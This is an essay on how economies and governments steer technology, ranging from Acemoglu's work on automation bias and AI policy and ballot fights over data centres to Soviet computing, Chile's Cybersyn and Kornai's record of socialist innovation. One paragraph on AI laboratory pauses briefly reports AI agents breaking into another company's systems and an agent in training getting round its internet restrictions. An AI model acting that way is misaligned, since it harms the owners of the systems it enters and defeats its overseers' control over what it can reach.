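There is good evidence that inventors respond in this way. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2016 that carmakers facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu studies automation using patents from 66 countries between 1986 and 2015. Where the ratio of older to younger workers rose by 1%, patents shifted towards automation by 1.14% in the long run, presumably because fewer people were available for manual work.

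Acemoglu then estimates how far market outcomes are from what would be best for society. Workers who lose a job typically earn about 15% less afterwards. An employer who automates counts the whole wage as a saving, but part of that saving is the worker's loss. Acemoglu makes similar calculations for medicine, where cures earn higher profit margins than prevention, and for energy, where polluters do not pay for the damage.

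| Balance between technologies | How far the best ratio lies below the market's | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Automation relative to other industrial technology | 18% | about 1% of consumption |
| Cures relative to prevention | 55–57% | 5–6% of health-care consumption |
| Fossil-fuel relative to clean technology, counting damage in the US only | 43–56% | 2–3% of consumption |

The automation estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, and other versions give a gap of anywhere from 9% to 66%. The estimate is also based on industrial machinery patented before today's language models existed. If AI resembles those machines, the estimate supports moderate taxes and subsidies. The model doesn't include mass unemployment or extinction, so the estimate doesn't apply to either.

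### AI for mechanics and nurses

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It calls a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skill more valuable. Two of the three aircraft-repair tools they imagine show the difference. One uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through every step of a repair. The other analyzes a trained mechanic's photographs and notes, suggests tests, and creates realistic practice cases. Both could help get planes repaired, but only the second gives people a reason to train as mechanics.

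They give several reasons why companies might make too few tools of the second kind. Developers already know how to sell automation to large firms, and many AI researchers see AGI as the field's highest goal. Employers may also want workers to be easy to replace. A firm whose product depends on its workers' special knowledge has to share its profits with them, so its managers may automate even if this lowers output, as long as the owners end up with more. James Nasmyth told the commission on trade unions much the same about his machine tools. Marx and these economists agree about the motive but propose different remedies.

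Acemoglu and colleagues list nine policies for steering AI, including competitive research prizes, stricter merger control, payment for people whose work trains AI, and a tax code that no longer favours software over employees. The most promising is public purchasing. American governments pay for 43% of health care and 92% of school education, so they can tell suppliers what kind of AI they want. In an earlier use of this influence, a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalised those that did not, and adoption rose from roughly 10% to nearly all hospitals within a decade. However, many doctors came to blame the records for hours of clerical work, which shows that getting hospitals to buy a technology is easier than making sure it helps the people who use it.

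Public research money is a weaker tool. Acemoglu and colleagues think the roughly $3 billion a year the federal government spent on AI research from 2022 to 2024 is enough to make a difference. That might be true in a neglected field such as tools for teachers, but four technology companies now spend that much on capital goods in about a day and a half.

Their critics doubt that anyone can tell which AI is pro-worker. The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that the term has no clear meaning. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that a technology's effect on jobs depends on millions of business decisions that no official can foresee. It is hard to classify an assistant that lets nurses diagnose patients, for example, because it makes nurses more valuable and doctors less so. But a government does not need to classify every product to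 stop taxing employers more for hiring a person than for buying a program.

A larger weakness is the expectation that AI will remain too unreliable to work without a human expert. Acemoglu and colleagues believe AGI is distant, though they admit they cannot rule it out. AI agents have since completed much longer tasks. If agents become dependable, employers will have less reason to buy tools for mechanics, and persuading them will take larger subsidies. The Hamilton Project, which published the proposal, quotes Acemoglu as saying that AI could create many new tasks, but "this is not the direction that AI is going."

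### Technologies that capitalist countries held back

Capitalist countries have restrained technologies far more firmly than a tax on automation would. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), dread of new technology in the 1970s sometimes led people to support bans, most notably on nuclear power. In 1975, thousands of protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the authorities eventually abandoned the project. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf, which never ran. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, but every reactor they ordered in the next five years was cancelled, and they then ordered none for about three decades.

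Protest was only one cause. After the 1973 oil shock, demand for electricity grew much more slowly, while interest rates and building costs rose. Protesters added to those costs by filing lawsuits and demanding stricter safety rules, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 strengthened their case. Together these pressures changed how fast countries built reactors and where they invested in energy. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and has since fallen to about 9%. The change was easy because countries could use coal and gas instead, though coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have.

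France also had large protests, and police killed a demonstrator at Creys-Malville in 1977. But its state-owned electricity company had government backing and did not have to persuade private investors. By 1990, nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. In the United States, private ownership gave protesters leverage over the industry because delays frightened lenders. A publicly owned AI industry might be harder to stop than a private one.

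Nearly thirty years after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, there is still no confirmed birth of a cloned person. Within weeks of the announcement, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. Britain made it a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries have banned it, though the US Congress never has. The bans affected the direction of cloning research, since scientists went on cloning animals and in 2018 announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. People gave up little by not cloning humans, because infertile couples had other treatments, few people wanted a clone, and the method was dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs.

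European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998. They resumed in 2004, after the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against Europe in 2006. Even so, European farmers grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain. Elsewhere, farmers plant modified crops on about 200 million hectares. Europe therefore changed the direction of its own farming without stopping the technology's spread. European farmers could easily use conventional seed instead, and Europe still imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soymeal a year for animal feed, most of it genetically modified.

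No single past case matches AI. Banning its use to make sexual images of real people resembles the ban on cloning, because few legitimate businesses depend on that use. Slowing frontier AI would be more like stopping nuclear power if there were no coal to replace it, since nothing else yet offers what investors hope to get from frontier AI.

### Laws and pauses

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that lawmakers postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, including hiring and credit decisions, to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendments ban AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material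 from 2 December 2026.

In the United States, binding law on frontier AI comes from the states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. President Trump has tried to override such state laws, as Technology and Society notes. None of these laws, European or American, limits how much computing power a developer may use, so they affect how companies build and sell AI more than how fast it advances.

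AI laboratories have briefly slowed their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold, which ended on 28 August, on its largest planned training run. In September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

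These pauses count against the claim that competition makes caution impossible. But they followed embarrassing incidents, and each company decided for itself when to stop and what would justify starting again. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer stop if a competitor was close behind. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, which may make a future pause harder.

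On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

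### Data centres on the ballot

Voters have been much tougher on data centres than their governments. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that, by 13 November, voters had chosen to limit development in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided that year. Four more were due in December. One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that AI firms had put millions of dollars into races in Ohio, but voters there still approved all 21 of the restrictions before them.

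Local campaigns against data centres have so far had little visible effect on total construction. The data-centre capacity under construction in the United States grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026), though most of the votes came after that growth and their effect is not yet known. An industry analyst told CNA that developers will probably take blocked projects elsewhere. If the next county accepts a data centre that a town has refused, computing doesn't become scarcer. For local campaigns to raise the price of computing, as Dean argues they do, communities across a much wider area would have to refuse data centres.

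Statewide limits would do more. Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) reports that in April the Maine legislature voted to stop permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. Campaigners in Ohio want to amend the state constitution to ban sites above 25 megawatts. One of the largest AI data centres can draw forty times that much. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that the campaigners had collected perhaps 150,000 signatures by mid-November. They will need about 459,000 valid ones. The requirement rose because it depends on turnout, which was unusually high in November. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has promised a moratorium with conditions, which the campaigners consider too weak.

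### Public shares in AI companies

Some proposals for public ownership would give people only money, while others would also give them control. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies to support people who lose their work, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Either would leave the companies in charge of what they build. Senator Sanders wants the public to hold voting shares so that it has "the ability to stand up and say no".

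Sanders's bill would have trouble both paying out money and steering AI companies toward caution. The fund would hold about $7 trillion in shares, by the estimate TAG24 gives, and pay out 5%, or $350 billion, a year. It could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, but Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms make no profit. Because the fund would depend on those dividends, voting for caution would be costly.

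Senator Angus King raises a related objection in Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that a government that owns shares in a company has a "built-in conflict of interest" when deciding whether to regulate that company. Norway's oil fund, which Sanders admires, limits the problem by holding no more than 10% of any listed company, but a stake that small could not give a government control either. Schneier and Sanders would avoid shares by splitting a nationalised laboratory in two. Public researchers would develop models, as in national laboratories, and regulated utilities would run the data centres.

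### Capture and withheld investment

Many socialists think such reforms will fail because companies have too much power over the governments that would carry them out. Part of that power comes from lobbying, campaign money and jobs for former officials. The free-market economist George Stigler also argued, in 1971, that industries commonly win control of their own regulators. Companies have another kind of power because governments need them to invest, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1982. Voters punish governments for unemployment, so if a reform frightens investors into spending less or going elsewhere, the government retreats, even if the investors never lobby or conspire. François Mitterrand's government nationalised banks and large companies in France after 1981. Money left the country, the franc fell, and in 1983 he turned to austerity.

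There is evidence of both kinds of power in AI politics. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophes, after much of the industry strongly opposed it, and a year later he signed a milder law. Also in 2024, Meta withheld a new model from the European Union and Apple delayed AI features there, each citing European rules. In 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act, and they got postponements of twelve to sixteen months. The technical standards companies needed were also not ready, so pressure from business may not fully explain the postponements.

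Reformers can reply that firms also lose. American utilities, for example, wrote off billions of dollars on unfinished reactors. Europe's restrictions on modified crops survived both a defeat at the World Trade Organization and a loss of investment. The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, and Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe the following year. European governments kept the restrictions because few voters wanted the crops and farmers could manage without them. BASF's move took away only a small part of the economy, whereas investors in Mitterrand's case could hurt the whole economy.

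AI investment is now so large that a government that caused a sharp fall in it would risk losing jobs, tax revenue and savers' money. Someone who wants better AI would see the lost investment as a drawback of reform, while someone who wants slower AI would see it as success, unless the companies simply built their data centres elsewhere. A country that turned away data centres could still use AI from abroad, just as Europe could refuse modified maize and go on importing modified soya. That would make its refusal easier to keep up, but less effective at slowing AI.

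## What the Soviet and Chilean governments did with computing, and how planned economies innovated

The Soviet government had abolished private investors, so it never had to worry about them taking their money abroad. From the 1930s it owned almost every factory and laboratory in the country, and later almost every computer. If the economic system determines which technologies a society builds, Soviet technology should have differed noticeably from American technology. Chile's elected socialist government of 1970–73 had far less time and money, but it tried to build a computer system that suited its politics.

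### Taylor's methods under Soviet management

Lenin already saw a use for Frederick Taylor's methods in 1914, when he condemned them as enslavement. His article that year predicted that workers would one day use them to run production themselves and shorten the working day. He blamed the owners more than the method, an early form of the neutrality thesis. By the spring of 1918, industry was collapsing and hungry workers were leaving the cities. In *The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government*, Lenin endorsed Taylor's system and called for piece rates. Left-wing Communists in his party objected that these measures would give managers back their power on the shop floor, but they lost the argument.

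In the early 1920s Aleksei Gastev, a metalworker and poet, set up the Central Institute of Labour in Moscow. His instructors divided the use of a hammer and chisel into separate movements and drilled trainees in each. Other Soviet advocates of efficiency complained that Gastev left workers no part in designing their own work. To learn mass production, the government signed a contract with Ford in 1929 for help in building a car factory. Managers in the 1930s paid most industrial workers by the piece, and the state used the records set by "Stakhanovite" workers as a reason to raise everyone's quotas.

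Soviet ideology allowed all this, but the government hurried because it feared foreign powers. Stalin told industrial managers in 1931 that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Public ownership made some difference on the shop floor. Soviet factories were chronically short of labour, so managers often tolerated slow work that an American employer would have punished. But the machines and the methods for using them were still largely American.

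### Cybernetics condemned and adopted

In the early 1950s the Soviet press denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Critics borrowed from one another's articles, and few had read Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named the field in 1948. *Russian Scandals* (Gerovitch, 2001) likens the campaign to the parlour game of that name, in which a story changes as each player passes it on.

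The campaign against cybernetics did not interfere with computer development, which the state and the military gave a high priority, as Kirtchik explains in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*. According to the magazine Nautilus, engineers built seven copies of one room-sized machine for military work that ranged from the hydrogen bomb to missile defence. They professed support for the campaign in their political education sessions but kept designing control systems on cybernetic principles. They did have to choose their words carefully, because even "logical operations" was a risky phrase that might imply a machine could think.

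In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, three scientists published the first favourable Soviet article on cybernetics, which Renato Flores (2022) introduces in *Soviet Cybernetics*. The article's main author, Anatoly Kitov, was an army officer. By October 1961, official attitudes had changed so much that scientists published a collection called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in time for a Party congress, as Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*.

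Military competition kept Soviet computing going while it was ideologically out of favour. Once that changed, planners hoped that computers would run the economy. A CIA report on Soviet research up to May 1964 suggested that machines able to improve economic and strategic decisions would particularly help a "relatively monolithic system" like the Soviet one.

### Glushkov's network and the ministries

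Kitov made the first serious proposal in 1959, when he urged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to let the army's computers also serve the civilian economy and criticised the defence ministry for its slowness. The ministry rejected the idea, and Kitov lost his post and his Party membership. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, then developed a much bigger plan, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, treats Kitov's scheme as the forerunner of OGAS.

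Glushkov wanted a three-level national computer network. Thousands of small computing centres in factories and offices would record stocks, orders and output. They would pass the figures to large centres in the main cities, which would report to a national centre in Moscow. Planners could then follow the economy as it changed, instead of waiting for paper reports, and calculate what a change in one industry would require of the others. An early draft also proposed replacing cash with electronic records of payment, but Glushkov dropped that part on the advice of the president of the Academy of Sciences.

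Glushkov estimated that the network would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and be harder to build than the space and nuclear programmes combined. He promised it would earn the money back several times over. Economists proposed instead to let factories keep more of their profits and to give their managers more freedom. By Glushkov's account, they said this reform would cost no more than the paper for the decrees. The government tried a version of it in 1965.

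The network would also have shown Moscow each factory's real stocks and capacity, which would have weakened everyone who benefited from hiding them. Soviet factories commonly understated what they could produce so that planners would set them easier targets, and they hoarded materials in case deliveries failed. Ministries used the same unreliable figures to bargain for resources. The planning commission, the statistical office and the finance ministry also disagreed about who should run the network, since each stood to lose influence if another got control.

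In October 1970 Glushkov presented his plan to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. Both the Party leader and the prime minister were absent. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, argued against the plan. As Glushkov remembered the meeting, Garbuzov praised a poultry farm near Minsk where a simple machine controlled the lights and music for the hens, and suggested automating things of that kind first. The Politburo let ministries build their own computer systems but did not create a strong agency to connect them. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces several such proposals through a "maze of Party and government agencies" that kept revising them.

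The ministries did buy computers. Kirtchik notes that Soviet industry adopted separate automated management systems on a large scale from the 1970s, and that researchers were still trying to connect them in the 1980s. The computers strengthened the divisions that Glushkov had wanted to overcome.

Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, contrasts this failure with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which went online in 1969. He attributes its success to well-managed state subsidies and collaboration between researchers. On this reading, the American project had some of the virtues that socialists claim for public planning, while the Soviet agencies fought each other for control, as rival firms might.

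ARPANET and the Soviet network were very different projects, though. ARPANET began by connecting four research sites, and nobody lost power when those sites exchanged files. American companies would presumably have resisted a network that let the Treasury inspect their warehouses every day. Design mattered too. The Times Higher Education review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* calls the planned Soviet system complex and rigidly directed, almost the opposite of the flexible networks being developed in the West. A small network with a less threatening purpose might have done better in the Soviet Union.

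Official ideology and competition with the United States both favoured the network, but institutions kept the Soviet government from building it. The ministries slowed the technology, though no one had decided that society would be better off without it. A state that owned the AI laboratories might also fail to steer them towards a single public purpose, because its offices would have their own interests.

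### The decision to copy IBM

Soviet engineers designed good computers of their own in the 1950s and 1960s. The best known was the BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's team completed in the late 1960s and which stayed in production for nearly two decades. But several ministries had built machines that could not run one another's programs. The country also had few programmers and hardly any software for factories or planning offices.

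IBM had solved a similar problem in 1964 with the System/360, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs. Soviet officials considered developing their own family, and a British company, ICL, was willing to cooperate. Lebedev opposed copying IBM because a copy would always be behind the original. Others answered that an IBM-compatible machine could run an enormous library of existing programs, which Soviet users could take without paying. In December 1969 the Soviet Union and its eastern European allies agreed to build a common series modeled on the System/360.

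The first of these machines went into production in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM's. By then IBM had announced the System/370, six months after the socialist governments signed their agreement. Western export controls on advanced electronics made catching up even harder.

Soviet institutions had created the problem, and IBM's lead made the American solution attractive. Marxism seems to have had little to do with the decision to copy IBM's design. The result gives some support to the view that new owners of a technology inherit its designers' choices as well as the hardware. IBM had designed its computers and software largely for big companies and government departments that processed records in bulk. Soviet ministries wanted to do much the same thing, so they had little reason to object to the design. The decision also shows how strongly an existing stock of software can influence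 which technology a government adopts. If a socialist government took power today, its cheapest way to get capable AI would be to download an existing model, along with whatever its developers had built into it.

### Soviet AI

Soviet computing differed from American computing more in AI research than in hardware. In 1986 Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general who led Soviet AI research, asked the Academy of Sciences to support AI while telling it that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". Most of his colleagues agreed that a computer could help people think but could not think for itself.

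Their two main reasons, according to Kirtchik, were that machines could calculate but not create, and that human thought was social, produced by generations of people acting together as well as by individual brains. Official Marxist philosophy encouraged both ideas, but they were also popular with semi-dissident scholars. In a 1961 story by the science-fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 young mathematicians gather in a stadium and pass ones and zeros to each other for hours by fixed rules. Afterwards they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, although none of them understood what they were doing. The American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument, known as the Chinese room, in 1980.

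Soviet researchers therefore spent less effort imitating one person's reasoning and more on managing large organisations. Dmitry Pospelov, no relation to the general, worked on what he called situational management. He thought nobody could write a complete set of equations for a seaport or a city, partly because the people there have free will. His programs would describe such a place in the rough terms people use, like "quite far" or "very close", and help managers decide what to do.

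He and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin criticised the General Problem Solver, an American program that searched for the best choice at each step as if finding its way through a maze. They argued that in real life people aren't given a maze and have to work out what their options are.

The Soviet AI establishment took the distinction between AI and operations research seriously, as its treatment of chess programs shows. A Moscow team wrote Kaissa, which became world computer chess champion, but members of the official AI programme classed it as operations research because it did not imitate human thought. They had more sympathy for Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion who tried for decades to program a computer to think like a grandmaster. His program never became competitive. He later offered its method for scheduling repairs at power stations and for long-term economic planning.

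This is the best Soviet evidence that a different society can take AI in a different direction, but it concerns research more than products, and the difference was smaller in practice than in theory. Kirtchik compares Pospelov's "Granite" project to an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge as rules, and American companies were investing heavily in expert systems in the 1980s. The official programme also left out some of the Soviet work that now looks most important. At the Institute of Control Sciences, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a mathematical theory of how machines learn from data. Vapnik moved to the United States around 1990, and at Bell Labs he and his colleagues turned the theory into one of the most widely used machine-learning methods of the next two decades.

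The Soviet programme was also much smaller. In 1975 the country had 30 to 35 specialists able to lead an AI project. Germogen Pospelov estimated in 1986 that 250 people worked in the field, compared with probably several thousand in the United States. They had no dedicated journal or university department, and their computers were falling further behind. At an international conference in Tbilisi in 1975, a Soviet participant described the American papers as "without theoretical justification and generalization, but effective". The Soviet preference for theory may have come partly from Marxism, but researchers with too few computers would have favoured it anyway.

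### Cybersyn in Chile

Salvador Allende, who became president of Chile in November 1970, promised to introduce socialism while keeping elections, a free press and the rule of law. The state would take over the most important parts of the economy, and by the end of 1971 it had acquired the major mines and 68 other leading industries, according to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*. The government had trouble managing them, so Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help.

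Beer based his theory of management on the human nervous system, which regulates heartbeat without conscious effort. He thought factory managers should likewise deal with their own problems and report upwards only those they could not solve. Medina (2014), in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, describes how this was supposed to work. Engineers would visit each plant and choose about five figures that showed how well it was running, such as output, use of raw materials or the share of workers absent. The plant would send these figures every day. If one moved outside its normal range, a computer would warn the plant's management first. The warning would go to the committee for that industry, and then further up, only if the problem lasted beyond an agreed time.

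Glushkov had planned to send information on the whole economy to the centre, whereas Beer wanted to discard most such information on the way. Beer called deciding how long to wait before intervening in a factory "designing freedom".

The system had four parts, and the team completed them to very different degrees:

| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines, satellites or microwave links, to connect state firms with Santiago | The government used it regularly |
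| Cyberstride | Software to check the daily figures and forecast trouble | First results in March 1972; 26.7% of nationalised industries included by May 1973 |
| CHECO | A simulator for trying out economic policies | Never got beyond experiments |
| Operations room | Seven chairs surrounded by screens, where officials would make decisions | A prototype with limited functions at the end of 1972, never put to use |

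Chile had fewer than fifty computers in the late 1960s, all from American companies. The team started on an IBM System/360, the model Soviet engineers were copying at the time, but switched to a less busy Burroughs machine when they had to wait more than 48 hours for results. They also found 400 telex machines a previous government had bought and never installed. An American credit squeeze made imports difficult, and Americas Quarterly reports that Beer carried spare parts into the country himself. The system's "real-time" reporting was in practice once a day. The Chileans designed it to work with the equipment they had, as Chinese AI developers later did when they had fewer advanced chips.

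### The October 1972 strike

In October 1972 truck owners stopped work over a plan for a state transport company in the far south. Shopkeepers and many professionals joined them, hoping to halt the economy. Flores set up an emergency centre where twenty telex machines handled about 2,000 messages a day, by Beer's estimate. Officials used the machines to find out which roads were open, where fuel was running out and which trucks were available. An energy official told Medina that the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers.

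Medina thinks the telex network helped the government survive the strike. A government with no interest in cybernetics could have used such a network too, and the forecasting software, simulator and operations room played little or no part. The strike also ended in negotiation, and Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. Observers quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Chile’s costly strike over* said the strikers accepted terms almost identical to an offer Allende had made two days after the strike began.

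Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, ran the first econometric test of the system's effect. He estimates that the strike cut Chile's industrial output by roughly 9%. He predicted how badly the strike should have hurt each of twenty industrial sectors, using monthly figures and a model of how much each sector depended on trucks. The four sectors the government had prioritized did better than predicted, by an average of 17 points on the output index.

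Edwards tested whether chance could explain the priority sectors' advantage over the others by comparing it with what random choices of priority sectors would produce. The real gap was at the 90th percentile, so about one random choice in ten would look as good. This is weak evidence by the usual standards. The sectors that did well also tended to have state ownership, simple supply chains and army help with distribution, any of which could explain part of the result. In food and beverages, where coordination mattered most, priority gave no measurable protection.

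### Politics in the design

Beer and Allende wanted the system to give workers more power. Beer proposed that workers make the models of their own factories. The operations room had large buttons instead of keyboards, partly so that workers' committees could use it one day. Workers at Mademsa, which made electrical equipment, cited the system's figures when they asked for bonuses.

Much of this was never put into practice. Beer's design required warning the factory before the development corporation, but the engineer who ran the software recalled that his office received data each afternoon, processed it and sent the results straight to the corporation. Used this way, the system was an ordinary means of central supervision. Mademsa dropped it when the manager who supported it left. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024), a critique from the left, calls the project a "masterful branding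 effort" and denies that it was a road to socialism.

Beer warned that his tools could become instruments of oppression if a government took them apart and used them separately. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. By Beer's account, some members of Chile's opposition parties sent letters praising the design, though they rejected the role it gave to workers. Other critics in the opposition called the system a new form of government surveillance. Socialist politics had led to an original technology, but its socialist purpose depended on who controlled it and could be removed quite easily.

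Flores decided after the strike that no information system could deal with inflation, falling copper prices and the danger of a coup. When truckers struck again in August 1973, the network still showed which roads were open but could not stop people from attacking the trucks. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew Allende's government, and the project ended with it.

Because of the coup, nobody knows whether the finished software would have given useful warnings, whether officials would have respected the factories' freedom once they could see everything, or whether workers would have gained influence from it. Soviet planners had decades to build a network and failed for reasons within their own system, while the Chilean team had less than two years and was under economic attack from a superpower. Its unfinished work is therefore much weaker evidence of what democratic socialism can build.

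### Kornai's list of new products

The economist János Kornai, who spent most of his career in socialist Hungary, compared capitalist and socialist economies across a much wider range of technology. In *Innovation and Dynamism*, Kornai (2010) listed breakthrough civilian products since the Russian Revolution and recorded where a company first brought each one to market. He chose products that changed people's daily lives, such as the computer and the mobile phone. He concluded that capitalist economies introduced every one of them, and that socialist economies could at most develop new military products.

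This claim is about innovation, which means getting a product into wide use, not about invention. Socialist countries had plenty of inventors. One of Kornai's examples is Marcell Jánosi, a Hungarian engineer who designed a small floppy disk in a plastic case in the 1970s. Hungarian industrial managers decided that mass production was not worth the risk and let the patent lapse. A few years later, Western and Japanese companies made similar disks a standard part of the personal computer.

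Kornai also examined how quickly industries adopted techniques that already existed. Steelmakers used to pour molten steel into moulds, let it set and reheat it for rolling. In continuous casting, the steel solidifies as it moves through the machine, which saves energy and metal. Soviet engineers helped pioneer this method, and in the 1960s a plant at Lipetsk became one of the first in the world to cast all its steel that way. Yet by 1987 the Soviet Union cast only about 16% of its steel continuously, compared with nearly 60% in the United States, almost 90% in West Germany and over 90% in Japan.

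A lack of scientific talent does not easily explain the steel example, because the Soviet industry had the technique early. The state also owned every steelworks, so the planners could have ordered all of them to adopt it.

### Why managers avoided new methods

Kornai begins his explanation with rewards. The founder of a successful capitalist company can become enormously rich, while a socialist inventor might get a bonus and a medal. The American economist Joseph Berliner showed in a 1970s study of Soviet industry that factory managers could even lose by adopting a new method.

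A hypothetical factory manager has to make 1,000 motors a month and gets a bonus of 30% of salary for meeting that target. A new production line would raise output to 1,200, but installing it would disrupt work for three months, and the manager would miss the target and lose three bonuses. Once planners noticed the higher output, they would raise the target to 1,200, so the monthly bonus would be no bigger than before and the manager would be poorer for having taken the risk.

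The Soviet manager, unlike the employer in Marx's example, had no rival who could put the factory out of business. Planners assigned customers to each factory, and since most goods were scarce, customers took what they could get. Kornai considers this lack of competition as damaging as the lack of rewards.

He also points to uncommitted capital. In 1998, an investor who had just seen a demonstration gave Google's founders a cheque for $100,000, before their company legally existed. Soviet plans allocated nearly all investment in advance, so an inventor whose ministry rejected an idea had almost nowhere else to go. Capitalist investors can fund hundreds of failures in the hope of one great success, but a Soviet official who approved that many failures would have had to answer for them.

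Kornai argues that the former socialist countries began to innovate after 1989, under capitalism. His best example is Skype, which programmers in Estonia developed in 2003 for a Swedish and a Danish entrepreneur. But after twenty years of capitalism, most of these countries still had few breakthrough products, so private ownership was evidently not enough to produce them.

### Objections to Kornai

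A list of famous consumer products favours economies that try to sell things to consumers, and it omits achievements outside the market. In 1959, for example, Soviet health authorities began giving millions of people the oral polio vaccine developed by the American scientist Albert Sabin, which the United States had not yet licensed. A socialist like Benanav, who wants investment to serve several aims, would want a list that included cleaner air or less exhausting work. The Soviet record on both was poor, so a fairer list would probably not vindicate central planning.

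Kornai's "every" is too strong, even on his own terms. In 1932 the Soviet Union became the first country to produce synthetic rubber from butadiene on a large scale, years ahead of Germany and the United States. In 1954 it became the first to connect a nuclear power station to an electricity grid. Such cases are rare, so his general finding still holds.

Russia was also much poorer than its rivals before the revolution, with income per person in 1913 somewhere between a quarter and a third of the American level. Poor countries seldom lead in technology, and most capitalist countries contributed little or nothing to Kornai's list either. Divided Germany offers a fairer comparison, because the two halves had shared universities and an engineering tradition. East Germany lost factories to Soviet reparations and skilled workers to the West, but it still had a strong industrial base. Its Trabant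 car changed little between the early 1960s and 1989. In the 1980s the government spent billions of marks on microelectronics, and in 1988 it presented a one-megabit memory chip, a type Japanese companies had been selling for some time. Western export controls partly caused the delay.

The Soviet Union's military and space achievements are harder to explain with a simple version of Kornai's argument. The country launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person in orbit in 1961, so it was clearly capable of innovation. The causes Kornai identified help explain this. Soviet weapons designers competed with the United States and sometimes with other Soviet design bureaus. The state gave them capital and first claim on materials, and their customer could reject bad work.

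Many of the Western products on the list also depended on state money. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist who studies public investment, has traced the internet, satellite navigation and touchscreens to government-funded research. Public agencies also paid for most early AI research in the United States. This weakens the claim that private capital is the source of invention. It weakens Kornai's claim about getting products into use less, because private companies usually did that. American governments could finance computing research for decades while private companies took the risk of selling the results, and a socialist government would have to create a substitute for those companies.

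### What the record implies for frontier AI

Soviet planning was weakest at uncertain ventures that needed many independent attempts, and at spreading good methods through ordinary industry. It was stronger when leaders knew what they wanted and could put resources into it. Neural networks were an uncertain venture until about 2012. Frontier AI is now closer to the kind of project that Soviet planning handled better, since developers know that more compute and data tend to produce better models. A planned economy might never have started the field, but if it had the chips, it might now keep up better than Kornai's history suggests.

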